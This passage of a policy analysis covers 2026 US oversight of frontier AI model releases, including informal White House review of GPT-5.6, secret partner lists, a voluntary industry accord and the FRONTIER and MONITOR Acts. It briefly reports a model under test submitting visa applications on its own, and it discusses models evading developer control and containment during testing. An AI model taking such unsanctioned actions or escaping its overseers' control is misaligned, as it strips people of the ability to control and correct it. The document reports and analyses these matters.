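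Officials worried that foreign militaries and intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, could use such models to find weaknesses in software, according to the German broadcaster DW. OpenAI's own tests gave them some reason for concern. On ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit software flaws, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing only about a third as much text. In tests on the code behind the Chrome and Firefox browsers, however, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not produce a complete working exploit on its own. OpenAI rated the model below the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety policy. The company had used more than 700,000 hours of processor time on automated searches for jailbreaks.

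The case for holding back Terra looks weaker, because OpenAI said that Terra performed about as well as its existing model, GPT-5.5, at half the price. But OpenAI also reported better hacking skills in all three versions, so officials may have wanted to examine each one. OpenAI did not say in its announcement whether the government asked it to hold back the whole family or only Sol.

CAISI then tested the models, although the June order had given it no part in the classified testing. OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. On July 7, a source told reporters that the administration had told the company it could go ahead. Late that night, OpenAI announced that all three models would launch publicly on July 9, after a 13-day preview.

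A White House official disputed the term "green light" in a statement to Axios (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). The official said that "no such permission is required or granted" and that decisions about the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies".

### How to tell a request from a requirement

The clearest evidence for the White House's claim that participation is voluntary would be a company that refused such a request, launched anyway and faced no consequences. No developer appears to have publicly refused and launched since June. The closest case is Anthropic, which officials say refused to withdraw Fable 5 and was under export controls within hours. Anthropic has not confirmed that account, and the case differs because Fable 5 was already on sale.

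OpenAI has called its cooperation voluntary, and Fortune (2026) contrasted this with Anthropic, which had no choice. But OpenAI's explanation suggests that it did not feel entirely free to refuse. It said that the limited preview was "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", yet launching to everyone on June 26 would have been quicker if the company believed it could do so safely. Its reasoning makes much more sense if it expected that refusing would lead to a longer delay. OpenAI may instead have given up two weeks of sales for goodwill while it was helping to design the permanent process, but companies do not usually do that to please officials who have no influence over their products.

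The messages between OpenAI and the two White House offices would help settle the matter. If an official mentioned export controls or government contracts, the request was effectively a threat. Evidence that officials struck names from the partner list or told OpenAI what to fix before July 9 would also count against the White House. But the White House's account would be much more credible if OpenAI had picked the launch date itself before CAISI finished testing.

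On the day of the preview, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning technology think tank Foundation for American Innovation, argued that the June order had in practice created an involuntary licensing regime, and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 had proved it. The left-leaning Center for American Progress agrees, and regards the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every later frontier model.

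This slightly overstates the case as a description of the order, because Commerce acted against Fable under a different law and GPT-5.6 launched before the order's framework existed. It describes OpenAI's position in June much more convincingly. The company's main rival had just lost two products overnight, so OpenAI had good reason to think that refusing would be risky, even if nobody said so.

The government needs no statute to make a request, and a court has little to review when a company agrees to it. To require the same thing, officials would have to cite a law, and clause 3(c) rules out section 3 of the order as a source of that power. An administration that wanted to influence releases without defending its authority in court would therefore have a reason to keep its requests informal.

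### The unpublished framework

The agencies' 60-day deadline was August 1. Two days later, the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not say what was in it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. An official said the administration was also talking with "many more" companies.

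On August 4, White House staff went over the finished document with invited companies, including Nvidia. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the staff had no plans to publish it and would give the details only to companies that took part. The AI Now Institute lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among them. The discussions generally excluded smaller companies and open-source developers, although Axios' sources said open-source models came up.

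Some of the contents leaked. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that, during the 30-day review, the models would be kept in high-security environments, with limited employee access and detailed logs of who had used them. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review. These rules seem sensible, since a stolen copy of an unreleased model could do more damage than an early launch. But the reported provisions cover only the handling of the model, and a developer also needs to know what happens if the reviewers find something they dislike.

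The coverage threshold is classified, so even a published framework might not have revealed which models it covers. The order lets developers ask the government whether a model is covered, but a small developer would have to decide whether to approach the NSA before reading the terms for handing over its most valuable product.

Lawmakers and advocacy groups asked for publication. A group of senators wrote to the administration for information. In September, more than 25 organizations sent a letter led by the advocacy group ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signers included Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually favor less regulation, and Free Press and Public Citizen, which usually favor more. The signers argued that the government has a basic duty to disclose how it reviews models before wide deployment. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued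 under the Freedom of Information Act for the framework and the legal authority behind it. According to The Next Web, the lawsuit is more likely than the letter to produce documents, which seems right because an agency can ignore a letter.

CBS News reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished, and the White House does not appear to have released it by early December.

### Who chooses the trusted partners

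Until the summer, developers picked their own early users. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing, and OpenAI chose those of Daybreak, its similar program for security work. In the spring, the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to give Mythos Preview to another 70 organizations. In late June, Commerce Secretary Lutnick went further and named the organizations that could use Mythos 5 while his export controls were in force.

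In mid-July, CNBC reported that the administration was taking over these decisions more generally. According to The Next Web's summary of the report, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, both companies would need explicit government approval for their partner lists. The approvals would come through Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws that the White House had launched that week. The White House again denied that it approves releases.

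The report is thinly sourced. CNBC cited two unnamed people for the general claim, but Quartz (2026) attributes the part about Gold Eagle to only one. That part also fits poorly with the June order. Gold Eagle appears to be the clearinghouse that the order required the Treasury to create to coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of patches. Under a separate section of the order, developers "collaborate with the Federal Government" to select trusted partners. If the source is right, the clearinghouse has a power that the order did not give it.

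Even on the milder reading, a developer no longer chooses its trusted partners alone. "Collaborate" could mean that OpenAI sends officials a list for their information, or that it removes any company they object to. The order sets no criteria for who qualifies beyond the aims of promoting secure innovation and protecting critical infrastructure, and it does not specify whose decision prevails if the developer and officials disagree. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America", although few people outside the administration understood the program. It was also unclear in August whether a foreign government could qualify.

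If the aim is to fix software before attackers can exploit it, it makes sense to start with large technology companies. The order mentions rural hospitals, but a patch to a widely used operating system also protects the hospitals that run it.

Partners could presumably use GPT-5.6 to build products as well as to check their security, because OpenAI provided it through its ordinary programming interface and through Codex, its coding tool. At list prices, a partner that moved its work from GPT-5.5 to Terra could have halved that part of its AI bill thirteen days before its competitors. That is a small advantage in most businesses, but a place on the list is worth more the longer the partner stage lasts, and the Glasswing partners had already had Mythos Preview for months.

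### Favoritism, secrecy and the government's case

The Center for American Progress worries most about abuse by the president. In one hypothetical example, the administration names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but not the Democratic National Committee, and the public never learns of it. The center also fears that officials could secretly demand changes to a model's outputs as a condition of release, since Trump has already issued an order against "woke AI". There is no public evidence that either has happened, but both would be hard to detect because the partner lists and the rules for choosing them are secret. A company left off the list also could not use the order to challenge the decision.

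The testers are also less independent than they were. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the order was being implemented, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. By November, CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the administration had recently asked the center's officials to report informally to a White House office. If CAISI clears a model now, outsiders have less reason to believe that the decision was purely technical, and fewer published results to check it against.

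In their letter, the 25 organizations complain instead about competition. Large companies that have read the framework would have an advantage even if every official acted in good faith, because the White House invited some companies to the briefing and left others out. The White House could remove much of that advantage by briefing the smaller developers, without publishing anything.

The best argument for secrecy is that attackers could learn from a published test what the government checks and what it misses. That is a good reason to classify the benchmark, as the order does, but a poor one for withholding the framework, which the order does not classify. Attackers would learn very little from the timetable, the names of the reviewing agencies and the terms of access. The administration does not seem to have made the security argument in public. The official who spoke to Axios gave a weaker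 one, that the White House would not necessarily publicize something merely because it was unclassified.

The informal arrangement is easier to defend for its speed. Officials had a working process for GPT-5.6 within days, while Congress had passed none of its release bills by early December. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September that technological progress had helped make the legislative ideas in an earlier House report obsolete. An informal arrangement can change with each new model, while a statute written around the hacking skills of mid-2026 models might already be out of date. Critics worry about this flexibility because a company cannot plan around a process that officials may change at any time.

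David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, attacked the process as too slow. On the day of CNBC's report, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one independent benchmark. Sacks wrote, "This is how you lose the AI race." He had defended the action against Anthropic a month earlier, so he seems to object to routine control over releases rather than to emergency intervention.

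*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, argues that the order and the export controls make who may use these models a national security decision instead of a matter for open political debate. A foreign hospital or bank has no vote in the United States and, as far as is publicly known, no procedure for asking to be on the list.

The administration's remaining argument is that it needs no statute, because a developer may show its model to anyone it likes and the government may accept the offer. This is correct as long as the developer is free to refuse. The argument therefore depends on the disputed facts about OpenAI's decision in June and on whether the next company to receive such a request feels able to refuse.

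### The September accord and the Super Intelligence Force

The accord that six companies signed with Trump on September 29 also relies on cooperation. Duball gives its formal name as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company agreed to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (how far they act as their developer intends) and to keep them from breaking into other computer systems. Outside auditors and a board committee then check whether those controls work.

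The June order lets the government look at a model before outsiders get it, while the accord covers the company's continuing internal controls, which also matter when the model is still deployed only internally. The accord's announced terms don't let an auditor delay a launch, and the White House announced no means of enforcement. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the accord "a start". Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

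Trump said at the signing that a committee of about ten people would oversee the effort. Five days later, he announced the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), which is probably that committee. News reports also call it the White House's AI task force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and his vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. Michael, a Pentagon official, said in October that export controls were an appropriate way to keep AI companies in line, so companies that negotiate voluntary commitments with the SI Force are dealing with someone who has openly defended compulsion.

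The force took its first action before its first official meeting. A State Department spokesman quoted by Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, said that a model Anthropic was testing had submitted visa applications. The force then told developers to report such incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", as quoted by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. The warning could have come from a regulator, but the accord the companies had signed stated no penalties.

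On October 15, the task force adopted its charter, which started a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle advanced AI. It commissioned the president's council of science advisers to report on the risks, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). The report is to cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. That scope is much broader than the June order's benchmark and could lead the government to review models for dangers other than hacking.

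On December 3, the task force and the six companies agreed on deadlines for a "nonbinding accord", according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have held a meeting of the independent board committee.

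The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have any standards to check. The agreement sets no date for finishing an audit, as Stan points out, so a company could meet every deadline even if no auditor had examined a model. The force's 120 days end in mid-February, about two weeks after the last of these dates.

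## The FRONTIER Act: duties that grow with a company's size

The White House has so far relied on companies' cooperation and an old export law to limit model releases. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department specific authority to stop a dangerous model in an emergency. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. Developers would not need approval before an ordinary release. They would mostly have to publish information, report incidents and let outsiders examine their work, and the largest companies would have to do the most.

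### The three tiers

Under the July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a company becomes a frontier developer when it trains, or begins to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10^26 operations. To enter either of two higher tiers, a company must meet thresholds for both revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months, including those of its affiliates. A company in a higher tier keeps the duties of the tiers below, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Lori Trahan's office.

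| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

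A developer in the lowest tier must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time the model is released. The report covers intended uses, restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk made under the developer's safety framework. Since developers in this tier don't need a framework, the risk section could be nearly empty. The developer also has 72 hours to tell Commerce about a critical safety incident, such as the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over the model. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell law enforcement.

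A large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and decides whether to release a model or use it internally. An outside auditor checks each year whether the company followed the framework. The company also normally sends Commerce a quarterly summary of the risks from its internal use of models.

Registration is the part of the bill closest to a list of permitted companies. A large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it has paid a fee and filed a statement naming its main owners. Commerce would publish the names of companies that file. But the bill gives officials no grounds to reject a properly completed statement, and the penalty for operating without one is only $10,000 a day.

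A very large developer must also hire an independent verification organization, a private body that Commerce licenses. The yearly auditor checks only whether a company followed its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework is good enough. The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifier reports to Commerce and the company at the same time, at least every six months. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

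The company has 14 days to say what it will do about the verifier's recommendations. The bill does not list refusing to carry them out as a punishable violation, although Commerce could require some corrections by regulation. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objected that developers would still decide whether to release a model that poses a serious threat, even though they have a strong incentive to release it. This is true unless the secretary steps in. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act would instead require approval before release.

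Most violations carry a fine of up to $1 million for each day they continue. The US attorney general can sue to collect it, as can the attorneys general of states that sign up to receive the reports.

### Catastrophic risk and the emergency power

The FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, caused by one of three kinds of model behavior. The first is giving help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. The second is carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of the model's developer or user. A million small frauds spread over a year would probably not qualify, because the harm must come from a single incident.

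The definition excludes information that people can find in much the same form from sources other than AI models. This exception would not have helped Anthropic in June, when it defended Fable 5 by showing that other models could write the same exploit. One exploit would probably have fallen well short of the casualty and damage thresholds anyway.

If a model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, the secretary of commerce could suspend or restrict its development, release or internal use. This power covers all three tiers. The first step is a provisional order, which lasts up to 45 days and requires only a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem beforehand, unless the secretary explains in writing why there is no time. The developer then has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary has 30 days to hold it and decide. The secretary must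 also hand over the information behind the order and bears the burden of showing that the evidence is adequate.

A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days. The secretary can renew it only by making a new finding based on the facts at that time. Violating either kind of order can cost $10 million a day, and a person who does so willfully faces up to ten years in prison.

A developer can challenge a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until the secretary issues a final one. It can then sue in the federal district court in Washington, which may set the order aside as arbitrary or unlawful, and either side can appeal. Commerce's export controls on Anthropic lasted 18 days, so a provisional order of the same length would have ended before any judge could rule on whether the evidence justified it. But Anthropic would have received a list of conditions for lifting the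 order and at least a preliminary version of the explanation missing from Secretary Lutnick's letter.

The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue to stop any other attempt. But this might not prevent a repeat of the June order. Lutnick cited rules on military intelligence and emerging technologies, and a future secretary could do the same and deny that catastrophic risk was the reason. The clause would also do little about informal requests like the one OpenAI received, since a company that has agreed to wait is unlikely to sue.

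### Estimating training compute

Developers can estimate the computation in a training run with a simple formula:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are essentially the model's weights, and tokens are the fragments of words and other data that it learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six. Many large models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the formula counts only these active parameters.

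A model with 400 billion active parameters and 45 trillion training tokens gives:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.5 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^26 operations

A training run of 1.08 × 10^26 operations is 8% over the threshold. If a rented chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and costs $2 an hour, the run takes 75 million chip-hours and costs about $150 million. Most startups that train their own models therefore could not afford a run large enough to put them in even the lowest tier.

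The developer could get below the threshold by using 41 trillion tokens, which brings the total to 9.84 × 10^25, and the model would probably be almost as good. The company would have no duties under the bill if only this initial training counted, but the bill also counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and getting scored on the results. If that later work made up a tenth of all the computation, the total would be about 1.09 × 10^26, and the bill would cover the model.

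### The tiers applied to three invented companies

Suppose a small lab trains the 45-trillion-token model above. Over 36 months, the lab has earned $20 million and spent $300 million on AI. It belongs in the lowest tier, so it must publish a report when it releases the model and must report any serious incidents. It needs no safety framework, auditor or registration.

A well-funded entrant that has spent $4 billion on AI but earned only $30 million would also be in the lowest tier, because its revenue is below $50 million. It could train a model as capable as a market leader's with no more duties than the small lab. Once its revenue passed $50 million, it would become a large developer. After the bill's first year, it would then have 90 days to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register.

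The entrant is unlikely to turn away customers just to avoid an audit, since its investors want to recover their $4 billion. The gap matters more for a company that isn't trying to sell anything yet and uses its best models for its own research. The published framework and the quarterly reports to Commerce cover internal use, but such a company would not have to produce either.

An established leader has earned $60 billion and spent $80 billion, so every duty applies to it. But the maximum daily fine is $1 million for all three companies, which equals about 55 days of revenue for the small lab and 26 minutes for the leader. A judge could set a lower fine, but the maximum is a much stronger threat to the small lab, which has the fewest duties, than to the leader.

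### Regulating models or regulating companies

The bill uses both a threshold based on the model and the characteristics of the company to decide who is covered. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment, argued for dropping the model threshold and relying on the company's characteristics.

Their main evidence against compute thresholds was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. That month, California's governor vetoed S.B. 1047, a state bill built around the same figure of 10^26 operations. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason before answering, whereas many people had expected the next big advance to come from much larger training runs. A far smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but was almost certainly below California's threshold. These models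 also do better when they use more computing power to answer, which a threshold based on training doesn't count.

Even training compute is hard to define. A developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run from a saved copy. Ball and Ramakrishnan pointed out that a law would have to say whether the extra computation counts, and that companies could exploit those rules to stay just under the threshold. Regulators would then have to investigate training records, which would not make anyone safer.

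They suggested a trigger such as a company's total yearly spending on AI research or computing power. This would identify the five to ten American firms they considered to be at the frontier, even if training methods changed. Regulators could also examine practices that aren't tied to any one model, such as how a company protects secret algorithms and guards against sabotage by its own staff.

A spending trigger misses a small company that builds a dangerous model cheaply. It also gives companies a reason to move spending into another firm's accounts. To prevent this, the FRONTIER Act includes affiliates and counts spending however accountants classify it. But its definition of an affiliate mentions only control through an intermediary. Read literally, it could leave out a subsidiary that the parent company owns directly, which looks like a drafting mistake.

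Under the July bill, a company that never crosses the 10^26 compute threshold has no duties, however much it spends. A leading company that has crossed it still doesn't have to publish a release report for a smaller model like o1-mini. The size tests spare smaller companies the heavier duties but don't close these gaps in the compute test.

### Whether efficiency gains make the threshold obsolete

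As training methods improve, developers need less computation to reach a given level of ability. If the amount halved every year, matching the example model's abilities would take only 2.7 × 10^25 operations after two years, about a quarter of the threshold. Cheaper chips also let more companies afford a training run above the threshold, including companies whose models are far behind the best. The threshold can therefore miss dangerous models while covering ordinary ones.

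Under the bill, officials could correct only one of these errors, because Commerce may raise the thresholds but not lower them. It must review them at least every two years and take efficiency gains into account. If a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations turned out to be good at designing weapons, Commerce could not lower the threshold to cover it, and the emergency power would not apply either, so Congress would have to amend the law. Anthropic's draft bill has a lower compute threshold, which would delay this problem but not remove it.

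The 10^26 compute threshold is already a poor measure of danger, since even the small Haiku 4.5 could reproduce Fable 5's exploit. It still works fairly well for identifying the leading companies, because they keep training larger models. Ball and Ramakrishnan expected the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any compute threshold set in 2025. Officials could use the threshold to decide which companies to watch, but they should not treat a model below it as safe.

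### From the June draft to the November revision

The bill began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on June 4. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Representatives Subramanyam, Franklin, Peters and Houchin joined them, making three members from each party. The draft also covered workforce training, AI literacy, cybersecurity and international standards, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

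The House Democratic Commission on AI came out against it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry, civil society and labor groups also opposed it. The three-year override of state laws on AI development was especially contentious.

In July, the same six members introduced the frontier-model provisions as a separate bill. The draft had sorted developers by revenue alone, so a company with a huge budget and no sales could train frontier models without duties. The sponsors closed most of that gap by adding the spending tests and a lowest tier with no revenue minimum. They also cut the deadline for reporting incidents from 15 days to 72 hours and added the emergency power, but left out the draft's protections for whistleblowers. They narrowed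 the override of state law to transparency, audits and incident reporting but dropped its three-year limit. ARI complained that dropping the limit would restrict the states permanently.

The July version won over some critics. Lori Trahan's office says that Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the draft, endorsed it. The office's *What They're Saying* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction". Samuel Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, which had attacked the June executive order as involuntary licensing, praised the bill as light-touch regulation. Trahan's office chose these quotations, and several supporters added reservations. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, for example, wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were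 ready.

Fathom, an organization that promotes independent verification, particularly liked the plan to license competing verifiers. It argued that verifiers could improve their tests as the technology changed, while Commerce could revoke the license of any verifier whose work failed in practice. That flexibility is a good reason not to write a fixed test into the law. But only a handful of companies would have to buy these assessments, so a verifier might lose much of its income if it lost one client, which could threaten its independence. The drafters seem to have anticipated this problem, because the bill calls for conflict-of-interest rules and a yearly government report on verifiers' independence.

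In August, Subramanyam pushed for a September committee vote and for new language on containing models during testing. According to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), he was responding to the July incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) still listed the bill as pending in committee.

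On November 19, Trahan released a summary of a revised version and said that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues reported in their December 4 comparison that the revision would leave stronger state laws in force. It keeps the independent verifiers and the government's power to block dangerous models, but has no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues did not report any change to the July thresholds.

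Obernolte was still talking to Trahan but had not formally joined the new version. She had given up the override, which met a major objection from critics of the earlier texts but made the revision harder for Obernolte to support, because he had promoted the July bill partly as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules. H.R. 9925 will expire when the current Congress ends in early January unless it passes first. Democrats take control of the next Congress, which may make Trahan's version easier to advance, though President Trump could still veto it.

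### Small firms and incumbents

In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, Representative Franklin said that the bill would spare smaller innovators "unnecessary federal red tape". The July figures mostly support this. If a safety framework, a yearly audit and the staff to manage them cost $5 million a year, three years of compliance would equal at most 1.5% of what a large developer has spent on AI. The same program would take 5% of the small lab's $300 million, but the bill doesn't require the lab to have one. The most expensive duty, continuing assessment by a verifier, falls only on companies that can easily pay for it, so if anything, these rules put the leaders at a slight disadvantage.

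Companies that adapt other developers' models have more reason to worry, because the bill adds later fine-tuning to the original training run when it measures a model's compute. A startup that spends $100,000 adapting an open-weight model might therefore appear to have trained a frontier model if the original developer had exceeded the compute threshold. The bill defines a frontier developer by the computing power used in training, which probably means the company's own, but the wording is ambiguous. Because fines can reach $1 million a day, a startup may not want to rely on that reading.

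The bill singles out a group of incumbents for extra duties but gives them no exclusive right to release models. They could still gain an advantage if officials used the registrations and reports for other purposes. For example, an agency choosing trusted partners or suppliers might accept only registered developers, or only those with a recent verifier's report. A small lab does not have to register and would have no such report, so it could lose a government contract even though the exemption saves it money.

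## The MONITOR Act: no release without federal approval

The MONITOR Act would require a developer to wait for government approval before releasing a model. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer may release a model unless the secretary of commerce finds a reason to stop it. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, as part of a package on AI safety. His office said in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service that the bill would bring oversight to "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development".

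The December bill would give the government a veto over releases, but Schiff had asked for less a few months earlier. In August he was one of five signers of a letter criticizing the administration's unpredictable oversight of frontier models (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). The letter, *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Gillibrand, 2026), argued that this unpredictability gives customers a reason to switch to open-weight models from China. Schiff's *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) then praised the idea of placing independent monitors inside AI companies, who would evaluate and report risks but could not block a release.

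### What the bill would change

According to Hashim and colleagues, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would run the system, and independent verification organizations would evaluate the models. Federal approval would not excuse a developer from stricter state laws, which the bill leaves in force. Hashim and colleagues did not describe the bill's coverage threshold, deadlines or penalties.

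They also wrote that the bill in effect formalizes the Trump administration's current approach. Both involve waiting for the government, since OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 in June until officials were satisfied. But if the regulator refused a company's application under the bill, the company would have a formal decision to challenge, which OpenAI did not.

The biggest difference between the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act is who bears the burden of proof. The FRONTIER Act requires the secretary to show that the evidence for a blocking order is adequate, so a developer can release a model with ambiguous test results. A license requirement keeps the same model off the market unless the developer persuades the regulator to approve it.

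The change would also put much more pressure on verifiers that depend on the clients they assess. Under the FRONTIER Act, a bad report does not by itself stop a release. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* compared verification under the June House draft to a crash test, with the government setting the acceptable level of risk. If a verifier found a product too dangerous, an attorney general could go to court. Under a license, the verifier's report would probably be the regulator's main evidence, so a bad report could cost the client months of revenue.

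### One model from application to decision

Suppose a developer finishes training a model called Heron on March 1 and hopes to start selling access on April 15. An outside verifier spends four weeks testing whether Heron can help with weapons or break into computer systems, and whether its safeguards work. On March 29 the developer sends the results to the regulator, along with a plan for monitoring customers. Any license that depends on outside verification would need roughly these steps.

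The regulator might approve Heron, refuse it, or approve it with conditions. It could allow a hosted service but forbid publication of the weights, or require the developer to check the identity of anyone who asks for help with virology. Such conditions suit an official who is unsure, because the developer can still withdraw a hosted model.

If the regulator refuses approval, the developer could normally challenge the decision in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which Anthropic could not do in June. But courts tend to defer to agencies on technical questions, and a judge who finds a mistake usually sends the case back to the agency. A developer that wins may therefore get only a second review, months after it wanted to launch.

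The regulator might also never answer, which would keep Heron off the market. The Administrative Procedure Act requires agencies to finish licensing cases within a reasonable time, and a court can order a late agency to decide, but it generally cannot order the agency to approve. If Heron would have earned $5 million a day, a sixty-day delay would cost the developer $300 million in sales, even if the regulator then approved the release.

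Congress can write the opposite rule, under which an application counts as approved once a deadline passes. Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey received the application for thalidomide, a sedative. She thought the safety evidence was weak and kept declaring the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. By the time the company withdrew the application in March 1962, doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad. Congress changed the law that year to require the FDA's actual approval before a new drug could be sold.

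Kelsey's case is a good argument against automatic approval, since a less stubborn reviewer would have let the drug through. But requiring a decision on every application creates a backlog if the agency has too few staff. If the regulator receives twenty applications a year and can review only ten, twenty will be waiting after two years, and the next applicant will wait another two years for a review. The June House draft would have given CAISI $100 million a year, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*, for a system of private audits in which no federal agency had a veto. A licensing office would need enough staff to make a defensible decision on every covered model. One compromise would be to allow a limited, hosted release if the agency missed its deadline, but still require a decision before the weights could be published.

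Developers keep changing their models after launch, which raises the question of when an update needs new approval. Requiring an application for every update to Heron would make the queue grow very quickly, but requiring none would let the developer get approval for a cautious version and then loosen its safeguards. The law could require a new application only for substantial changes, but agencies can take years to define such terms. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that a 2022 law on reporting cyber incidents still has no settled definition of the incidents it covers.

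The regulator would also need to be able to revoke an approval. Unless a statute provides otherwise, the Administrative Procedure Act requires written notice and a chance to comply before an agency withdraws a license, with exceptions for deliberate violations and for threats to public health or safety. A newly discovered way to make Heron design a weapon would probably fall under the safety exception.

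### Licensing proposals since 2023

The idea became prominent at a Senate hearing on May 16, 2023, where Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an agency to license large models. He also wanted "tests that A.I. models must pass before being released to the public", as quoted in The Fashion Law's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation Tracker*. Microsoft supported a new agency and licenses for the operators of the most powerful models. IBM's Christina Montgomery, who testified beside Altman, preferred regulating particular uses of AI. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* replied that it was easy for Altman to favor licensing when OpenAI was already an established company.

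Altman later changed his mind. In May 2025 he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous" for America's lead in AI.

Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a framework in September 2023 under which an independent oversight body would license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. The body could audit those companies, and people harmed by a model could sue. *Licensing For A Better Future* (2023), by the campaign groups Encode Justice and the Future of Life Institute, backed a similar system with several tiers.

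The next spring, four other senators proposed a framework to prevent catastrophic harm. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, from the Office of Senator Reed, describes federal oversight of hardware, development and deployment, aimed at biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear threats. Developers would need a license to release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the type of license would determine how widely they could share it. A low-risk model might qualify for open publication, and a riskier one only for use by vetted customers. Senator Maggie Hassan joined the four on the U.S. Senate's *S. 5616* (2024), a bill that would have created an AI safety review office in the Commerce Department. Senator Mitt Romney introduced it on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before that Congress ended, so it had no real chance of passing.

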